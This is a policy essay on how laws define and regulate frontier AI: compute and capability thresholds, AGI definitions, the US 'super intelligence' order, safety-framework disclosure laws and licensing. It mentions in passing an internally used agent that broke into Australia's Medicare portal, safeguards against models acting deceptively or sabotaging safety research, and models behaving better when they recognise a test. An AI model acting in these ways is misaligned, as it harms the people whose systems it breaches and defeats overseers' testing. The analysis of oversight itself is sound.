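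As the threshold ages, it also causes the opposite error. Chips get cheaper and more companies can afford 10^25 operations, so the rule covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier. No single number fixes both errors, because lowering it to cover small, efficient models would also cover more of these ordinary ones, while raising it would miss more of the efficient ones. A legislature could instead cover, say, the ten models trained with the most compute each year. That would follow the frontier, but a developer couldn't tell in advance whether the rule applied to it, because that would depend on how much compute its rivals used.

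When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California AI bill in 2024, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold. The two decisions may be consistent, since SB 53 is a lighter law and a rough threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are modest, but a ban or a licence would need a better test.

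### Capability, size and use

A capability threshold applies when a model can do a stated thing, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon. This kind of threshold most directly targets the danger that lawmakers care about, and it doesn't go out of date just because training becomes more efficient. But somebody has to design a test for the capability, and the details of that test can decide whether the rule covers a model.

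If a rule applies once a model has at least a 50 percent chance of breaking into a practice server, whether it covers a particular model can depend on how the test is run. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten is far below the threshold if the testers allow one attempt. If they allow ten independent attempts and count any success, its chance is about 65 percent and the rule applies. The legislature, or whoever writes the test, must therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on. The test also needs replacing once the best models get nearly everything right.

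A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar shows what happens without those details. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The weapons condition is a reasonable subject for a test. The one about deception is much too broad if it means what it appears to mean, because a poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and the bill's sponsors surely don't want to ban poker programs. (An American capability threshold can also be impossible to read at all, since the government classifies the one for a "covered frontier model" under the June order in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence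 Innovation and Security* (2026).)

Company size is the easiest test to apply, because accountants already measure revenue. It spares small firms the cost of compliance, and counting affiliates stops a large company from hiding a project in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the world's most capable model and still not be a "large frontier developer" under SB 53. The test also takes effect late, since a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in June 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

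Rules based on use apply when someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans. The EU's high-risk categories work largely this way. The number of users can matter too. The EU counts 10,000 registered business users in the Union as a sign that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the EU market. Rules based on use work well for narrow AI but less well for general-purpose models, since nobody can list everything people might do with one. They also tend to take effect only after the developer has built the model and found customers.

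### Three difficult cases

**A distilled model.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". If the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model above, and the student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens that the teacher wrote, training the student takes about 9 × 10^23 operations. A recital to the EU Act (an explanatory passage that guides how courts read it) also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 in total. Together, the two steps use 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the EU threshold, although the student may have learned much of what the teacher can do.

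Lawmakers could also count the compute used to train the teacher, which would put the student at about 4.1 × 10^25 but would also cover a tiny model that had learned only to summarise emails. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, before later amendments, instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A capability test handles distilled models better, if someone runs it. A test based on company size works only if the distiller is a large company, and small companies can afford to train student models.

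A rule based on use will usually miss **a model that never leaves its developer**. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research and development before putting them on the market. California's definition depends on training, not release, so it covers an internal model once the developer begins a large enough training run. Covering internal models matters in practice, because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was one that OpenAI was using only internally.

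Capability tests can cover internal models if the law requires testing before internal use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar rule on 30 November. His outline for legislation would require companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a duty to assess risks before training would have to depend on something the developer already knows, most obviously planned compute.

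A training-compute threshold treats ten thousand cooperating AI agents running on copies of one model the same as a single copy answering a question. Copying a model adds nothing to its training compute, and the operations the copies perform while running don't count. If a customer builds the group from several small models instead, all of them may fall below the threshold.

A capability test can also miss the group if testers examine one agent at a time. An agent that finds a flaw in a server once in a hundred attempts looks unimpressive, but a thousand such agents would almost certainly find one if their attempts were independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. Agents can also divide the work and share what they learn. To capture this, testers would have to run the group as its operator plans to, which costs far more. A test based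 on use is the most promising here, because a rule can put duties on whoever operates the group, depending on how many agents run at once and which systems they can reach.

| Test | Distilled model | Internal-only model | Cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Often misses it | Covers it if the duty starts at training | Ignores the number of agents |
| Capability | Covers it if someone tests it | Covers it if tests come before internal use | Works only if testers run the whole group |
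| Developer size | Depends on who distils it | Covers it at a large company | Misses a small operator |
| Use | Covers it in listed uses | Misses it unless internal use counts | Can cover it through duties on the operator |

Regulators should use compute as a first filter, because it is easy to measure and known early, and then use measured capability to decide which models get the strictest duties. The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is also worth copying, because it lets the state deal with an efficient model that the threshold misses. This power leaves developers somewhat less certain about which rules will apply to them, so the authority should publish its reasons each time it uses it.

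A compute threshold suits engineers best, because they can check it from their own records. Planners get most from a size test, since they can count the companies in scope and staff an office accordingly, which they can't do from a list of dangerous abilities. Use rules serve citizens better, because a person can find out that a bank used AI to refuse her loan but can't count a model's training operations. Capability thresholds, once specified, most directly serve the evaluators who run the tests. They also give citizens the clearest reason for a rule, so a government that relies on compute should state which abilities it thinks 10^26 training operations might produce.

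### Whether a statute should say "AGI"

The EU and California set their thresholds without using the word AGI, but there is a fair argument for using it. Ministers and the public are arguing about AGI, and a citizen who reads "10^26 operations" can't tell what her legislature is worried about. A duty that applied to AGI by name would also cover it however developers built it, even with very little compute.

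People mean different things by "AGI". The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) defines it as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new and complex problems, about as well as people or better. The same organisation also describes AGI more broadly, as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive domains, and that description doesn't include code-editing or autonomy.

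Developers also disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a scale. A system reaches the "competent" level if it at least matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but the lowest level, "emerging" AGI, included the chatbots of that year.

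Forecasters use the most specific definitions because they need to determine whether a prediction came true. In a long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus, they predict when a single "weakly general" AI system will be able to pass a version of the Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A court could apply this list, but no legislature would want a safety law to depend on a video game, and a developer could avoid the law by not teaching its model to play.

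A model might write software and draft contracts better than most professionals, but only when asked, and be unable to change its own code. Under the Millennium Project's 2023 definition, it isn't AGI. It probably isn't under OpenAI's definition either, because it lacks autonomy. On DeepMind's scale, it might be competent AGI, depending on which other tasks it can do. Under Metaculus's criteria, the answer would depend partly on how it performs on the video game. A regulator or the company's lawyers could defend any of these answers.

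Companies have also had difficulty defining AGI when their own money was at stake. Parts of the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft once depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had. A government could also appoint a panel, but it would first have to tell the panel what counts as AGI.

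Vagueness matters more as the penalties rise. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that offenders could face decades in prison and that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. Roll Call describes the banned technology as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. This definition doesn't specify how many domains count or whose cognition sets the standard, and no experiment can test whether a system is capable of destroying humanity. As TechRadar points out, regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of abilities becomes unacceptable. Because that decision determines what the law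 bans, the legislature should make as much of it as possible itself.

A statute can still name AGI in its title and statement of purpose, so that citizens know what the law is for and courts know how to read an unclear clause. Its duties should depend on compute, tests and uses that a developer can check. An AGI that met none of these criteria would fall outside the statute, which is another reason to let an authority designate models individually.

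### An order to say "super intelligence"

In September 2026 the United States adopted a new official term for AI without a new definition. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order telling agencies to use it mentions no other consultation.

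Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The order's full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

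For now, the order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Spam filters meet this definition, so the order's term "super intelligence" includes them.

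The Millennium Project defines artificial superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of humans and develops its own purposes. A definition that depends on human-defined objectives would arguably exclude such a system, although a lawyer could reply that people set its original objectives. The official term therefore covers very ordinary software but might not cover what most people mean by it.

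On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord "on Super Intelligence" whose commitments concern frontier models. An American reading the news that week could therefore see the term used for all AI, for the most capable current models, or for the hypothetical technology that Sanders and Casar want to ban. A voter asked whether she supports a ban on superintelligence might well be confused, though a court probably would not be if Congress passed the bill, because the bill defines the term. The voter might also see "SI" on an agency's website, search the statute behind it for that term, and find nothing because the statute still refers to artificial intelligence.

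The order's rationale is that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence. It borrows an existing definition and leaves statutes unchanged, so it avoids changing anyone's duties by accident. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for most companies, since it places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties.

The definition still to come could matter more. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of super intelligence. He must also assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* lists the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act among the laws that a new definition could affect, and warns that federal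 terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards. If the new definition replaced the old one but covered only frontier systems, laws that now apply to all AI would apply only to those systems.

The order gives Kratsios little guidance. It directs him to reflect the capabilities in its opening section, which describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". The first phrase also fits ordinary software such as spreadsheets, and both arguably fit musical instruments. His draft would need to turn this language into a compute figure, a test or a list of uses to be useful to an engineer.

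The order requires Kratsios to send his proposal to the president by 28 November but, as Arnold & Porter note, leaves open whether the public will see it. By 4 December no news report of its publication had appeared, so outsiders could not tell whether he had met the deadline or comment on the wording. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, but a published draft would at least let companies and agencies prepare for a possible change.

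On the day of the deadline, Trump announced instead that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking, with an analysis of the costs to companies, and could face a First Amendment challenge for compelling speech, according to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Faisal's *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'* (2026) reports that the Commission had issued no proposed rule or guidance by that evening. One of the Commission's divisions had already adopted "super intelligence (SI)" in its examination priorities for 2027, which create no new obligations.

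## Laws that make developers publish safety plans

The least a law can require of developers is information. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. This approach appeals to legislators because the state doesn't have to know how to make a model safe, and because most of the big developers were already publishing such plans. However, each developer writes its own plan and can change it, so OpenAI, for example, decides much of what SB 53 requires of it.

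### SB 53 step by step

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages models that it uses only internally. The Act sets no thresholds itself. It requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a framework that described a weak approach to outside testing would probably still satisfy this clause.

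The developer must then comply with what it wrote. This is the strictest part of the Act, because a broken promise is a violation even if no law required the developer to make that promise.

Developers must also publish a "transparency report" before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A system card, the long technical document that developers usually publish with each model, can serve as the report.

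The Act does not require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally. Instead, large developers send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Act doesn't define a material modification or require advance notice. A developer could therefore relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and wait until 31 March to publish the change, although an attentive reader might spot it in the release report.

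Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve a redaction, and the Act has no procedure for readers to contest one.

The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold must still publish release reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. The attorney general might be able to use California's general law on unfair competition instead. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum penalty under that law as $2,500 per violation. Even the $1 million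 maximum is small for the companies it targets, since a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes.

### New York, Europe, China and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

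The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies much of SB 53 word for word but makes some changes. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which is harder to satisfy with generalities. A developer that wants to send its internal risk summaries less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which SB 53 does not require. Repeat violations can cost $3 million, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add publication duties by regulation. That power lets New York correct a weak duty quickly, though developers will have to follow changes in both the statute and the regulations.

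European Union rules require AI developers to tell officials more than they tell the public. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data on an official template, inform the companies that build on the model and keep technical documentation that the authorities can demand. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the code of practice requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signatories also send the office a report on each model, but they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

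China's filing system is older and has a different purpose. Under rules from 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion must file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. Measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 extended the duty to public chatbots that can do the same, and added a security assessment. Anyone can look up a filed algorithm and read a short outline of its purpose and how it works, but the company's self-assessment goes only to the regulator. Filings reveal little about catastrophic risk because the review is largely about banned content, including political content, and the 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

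South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label generated output. Developers of the largest systems (the threshold is 10^26 operations) must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must report the results to the science ministry, but the Act doesn't require them to publish those results. When the Act took effect, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

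| Law | What the public gets | What only the state gets | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, release reports, reasons for changes | Summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | The same, in more detail, and a list of developers | The same, and developers' contact details | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | Training-data summary; some summaries from code signatories | Full frameworks and model reports; technical documentation on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
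| China | Short description of the algorithm | Self-assessment and security assessment | 100,000 yuan under the 2022 rules; the regulator can also suspend a service |
| South Korea | Notices and labels | Results of safety measures | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

### The chain that disclosure relies on

A published plan makes a model safer only if someone who can act on it reads it and the developer changes course, either because that person acted or because the developer expected them to.

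Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined this chain in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 "targeted transparency" policies, in which a government makes companies publish specific facts to achieve a specific aim. Many of the policies disappointed, and Shen and colleagues summarise the reasons as poor information and loopholes that companies found. The policies that worked gave people facts they could use when they were making a decision. One of the book's successes was in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade in the window since 1998. Diners see the grade before they sit down, and restaurants with a C lose customers.

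Even that success has become doubtful. Early research credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues repeated the analysis with more data and found no such effect. A salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and as it passed, admissions fell just as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

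A safety framework is harder to use than a restaurant grade because few people face a decision it would inform. Someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday has no reason to compare developers' thresholds for biological weapons risk, but a hospital buying AI software, an insurer, or an attorney general considering a lawsuit might. Legislators drafting a disclosure duty should know who will use the document and for what decision, because that determines what it must contain.

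### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of the main transparency survey, appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. It therefore serves as a baseline and can't show the law's effect. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 based on whether they disclose particular facts about their models. They asked the companies for reports and gathered the information themselves for six of them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

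Some of that fall comes from changes in method, because the researchers rewrote the indicators between editions and added companies, including the first Chinese ones. But most companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower, with Meta falling 29 points and OpenAI 14, and a few stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

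The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish any of these, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly. Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that didn't. This may have little to do with the code, since a company that is already fairly open has less to lose by signing.

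Developers publish many risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and explain little about their methods. SB 53 requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but a vague sentence might meet that requirement.

Published information also has to be true, and checking it is expensive. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994, regulators tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A vitamin level is much easier to measure than a model's ability to help build a weapon. SB 53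 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether statements are true. It relies partly on employees to report violations, and it protects those who do. In September 2026, California created a way for outsiders to check developers' claims when Newsom signed two bills on independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Illinois has made audits compulsory.

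### Changes that readers miss

A developer can also publish a strong plan and weaken it later. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. For each change to what a commitment required, Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of it from the developer's own account of the revision.

The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 118 of these (30 percent) and described another 134 only vaguely, for instance by mentioning a group of commitments without explaining what had happened to them. Together, these make up 64 percent of the changes.

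Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or moved 230 commitments and strengthened 76. Their accounts of the changes failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", which leaves engineers no number to use when applying the threshold, although the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

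The 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Zhu worked alone, so no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the checks, even though the study included Anthropic's frameworks. Where the models' coding differed from Zhu's, the difference was mostly in whether an account had described a change clearly or only loosely, which affects the 64 percent figure but not the 30 percent figure.

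These documents now have legal force, so a company that quietly revises its own changes what the law requires of it. SB 53 calls for a justification of the changes, and the EU code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can meet either duty with a few general paragraphs. On the stricter count, developers' accounts of their revisions missed 60 percent of changes in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law caused the rise, but the figures show no improvement.

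xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, from June 2026, contains 44 material changes by Zhu's count, and 24 of them weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If SB 53 covers xAI, as its size suggests, the company should have published a justification. Zhu doesn't allege a violation, and a court might read "material modification" more narrowly than the study does. The attorney general could start by asking xAI for the document.

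Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of its largest one. Legislatures should require both, so that readers can find the material changes without searching through hundreds of trivial edits, and can check the list against the marked-up copy to see that it is complete.

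### Who reads the plans, and who can act

Most citizens won't read a safety framework, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. Shen and colleagues point to American home loans, where predatory lending continues even though borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms. They recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain them to everyone else.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that if a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for safeguards against it acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk, but the Midas Project found no sign of those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework,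 which it intended to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that its release report had clarified this intent.

Disclosure helped in this dispute, up to a point, because a small nonprofit could compare two public documents and find a discrepancy that OpenAI had to explain. But OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it and published the interpretation with the product. If a release report can narrow a framework in this way, the duty to justify changes becomes much weaker. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements wouldn't settle the dispute, because it covers misstatements about compliance but doesn't excuse a failure to comply. Only a court could decide which reading is right, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty there. No public enforcement case under SB 53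 appears to have followed this or any other complaint.

The Hugging Face hack exposed a different weakness, because officials with the power to act relied on journalists and the victim for information. OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. It revealed its part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An August letter to the company from several states (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) drew on press reports and Hugging Face's own technical report.

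A public register of safety frameworks would help the people who do read them. Under SB 53, developers publish frameworks on their own websites and don't have to keep old versions online. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number, and three earlier versions of an Anthropic compliance document that the company had withdrawn. California's experience with data brokers, companies that sell personal information, supports a single register. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) concludes that a central registry should make brokers' figures more consistent and easier to check, but that it also needs clearer definitions and a format that software can read. New York's regulator could set up a similar register, since the amended RAISE Act lets it require developers to submit their frameworks.

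### Whether developers change course

No published study appears to have tested whether SB 53 or the EU code has led a developer to delay a release, strengthen a safeguard or abandon a model. South Korea's Act is too new for a useful evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of developers' safety frameworks uncertain, partly because outsiders have seldom been able to assess whether developers follow them.

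There is better evidence that public attention makes companies disclose more. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But companies that disclose more don't necessarily behave more safely, and the drop in disclosure in 2025 suggests that the effect can fade.

Companies can also respond to these laws in ways that lawmakers did not intend. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring sesame is less risky for a company than trying to keep it out. An AI developer could similarly list every imaginable risk in its release reports, which would protect it in court but make the two or three risks that matter hard to find.

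### Seeing and holding to account

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), an article on the limits of algorithmic transparency, that seeing a system doesn't amount to understanding it, and that understanding it doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Disclosure can even harm accountability if a company publishes so much that the important parts are hard to find, or if it leaves individuals to deal with problems they can't solve. The important thing is how the people, companies and machines in a system work together, and a document about one part may reveal little about that.

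Defenders of disclosure can reply that a published promise creates legal liability. Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own framework risks a penalty, where before it risked mainly embarrassment. A false statement about its compliance is a separate violation. Companies can also be sued over misleading claims under more general laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, doesn't depend on a framework law. It alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Those claims are unproven, but the prospect of defending public statements in court gives companies a reason to word them carefully.

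The reply is right about specific promises. A court can enforce "We will not release a model that scores above 20 percent on this test" but not "we take a rigorous approach to evaluation", so liability gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Zhu's figures don't show that SB 53 has had this effect, since 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them before the law took effect and 72 percent did afterwards. Developers still have the incentive, though, because promising less is an easier way to avoid a $1 million penalty than doing more.

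A legislature can set a minimum for what a developer's promise must contain. New York is best placed to do this, because its regulator can make rules under an Act that already requires detail. The regulator could require developers to state, for each threshold in a framework, the test they will use, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and what they will do when a model crosses it. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but an engineer could apply them, and an attorney general could tell when a developer had ignored one.

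## Licences, pre-release testing and voluntary accords

A developer can comply fully with a disclosure law like California's and still release a model with an alarming safety report. Preventing this requires someone with the power to block the release, or at least a company that keeps a promise to stop. A licence system requires developers to get official permission before they build, release or use a model. In pre-release testing, an outside body examines the model first, though it can't always block the release. Companies that join a voluntary accord promise to check their own models.

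The same five questions apply to each arrangement. Are the criteria public? Who decides? Does the decision-maker publish reasons? Can outsiders challenge the decision? What happens when a model fails?

### Licences

Governments already license medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors. A licence requires a company to get approval before it sells a product, so a slow regulator delays safe models along with dangerous ones. A regulator can judge an application to train a model only on the developer's plans. A licence to release the model can depend on tests of the finished system, but by then the developer may have used it internally for months. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, the June order on frontier models, bars compulsory licensing, though Congress could still create a licence.

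The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) lists what an AGI licence might require. The organisation, an international network of futures researchers, first questioned 55 AGI experts and turned their answers into a list of possible requirements. It then asked a broader panel to rate and discuss these in a Real-Time Delphi survey from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants could return as often as they liked before the deadline to read other people's comments and edit their own.

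In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. The report lists 113 as answering none, which would make the total 342 rather than 338. Among those who stated a gender, 76 percent were men.

Under the scheme they discussed, each country would license AGI systems for non-military use and a UN agency would certify its licensing procedures. The developer would first have to "prove safety and alignment with recognized values" in an audit. The government would verify the developer's security and staff vetting, set criteria for when an AGI may act autonomously, and pass liability laws. Authorised third parties would make unannounced inspections after licensing. Users would keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, from which investigators could reconstruct a decision. The state could intercept chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders and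 reduce their electricity supply.

An inspector could check the security, the vetting and the logs with existing methods. Proving that an AGI is safe is much harder. If a developer tests an AGI 1,000 times without a dangerous failure, this shows only, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent (a common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests). If people then use the system a billion times a day, a 0.3 percent rate would mean 3 million dangerous failures a day. More tests would lower the limit, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. A licensing law would be clearer if it named a test and an acceptable failure rate, because legislators would then have to decide how much risk to accept.

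Some of the other requirements are worse. One is that developers respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction stories largely about how the laws go wrong. Another is that an AGI have a "compassionate capability", but no engineer could tell from that phrase whether a system passes.

The panel rated seven design concepts for the UN agency that would certify national licences:

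| Design concept | Share who rated it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Agility to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI | 56% |
| A clear distinction between governing AGI and governing narrow AI | 49% |
| National licensing procedures, described as a "trust label" | 39% |
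| An independent system that monitors compliance with licence rules | 38% |
| Auditing software embedded in every AGI | 29% |

The 39 percent figure leaves out anyone who gave licensing an 8 out of 10, so it should not be read as a vote against licensing. A "trust label" also sounds more like a quality mark than a permission. The question assumed that countries would license AGI, so participants who rejected the idea could only give low marks or write a comment. One wrote of believing "more in private competition than in public regulation".

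The panel's ratings can't show what the public wants, or what AI experts in general think. The Millennium Project recruited people through its own branches and contacts, and those who care about global AGI governance were presumably the most likely to take part. The organisation also has a stake in the answers, since it recommends regulating AGI nationally and internationally. Such a panel is more useful as a source of requirements and objections that a legislature can examine on their merits. One good comment on the off switch, the most popular concept, warned that human error could trigger it or an attacker could exploit it, and suggested shutting down parts of an AGI instead of the whole system.

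### Who can stop a release

In the summer of 2026, people at three leading developers called for outside tests of frontier models before release, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model does badly.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and would then recommend changes. It could not block the release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

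Khan (2026), in a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasts this with the framework that Anthropic published eight days later. Anthropic based its framework on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new aircraft design before airlines may fly it and can ground the aircraft afterwards. The framework would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Reversal should work while a model runs on the developer's own servers, but not once people have downloaded their own copies.

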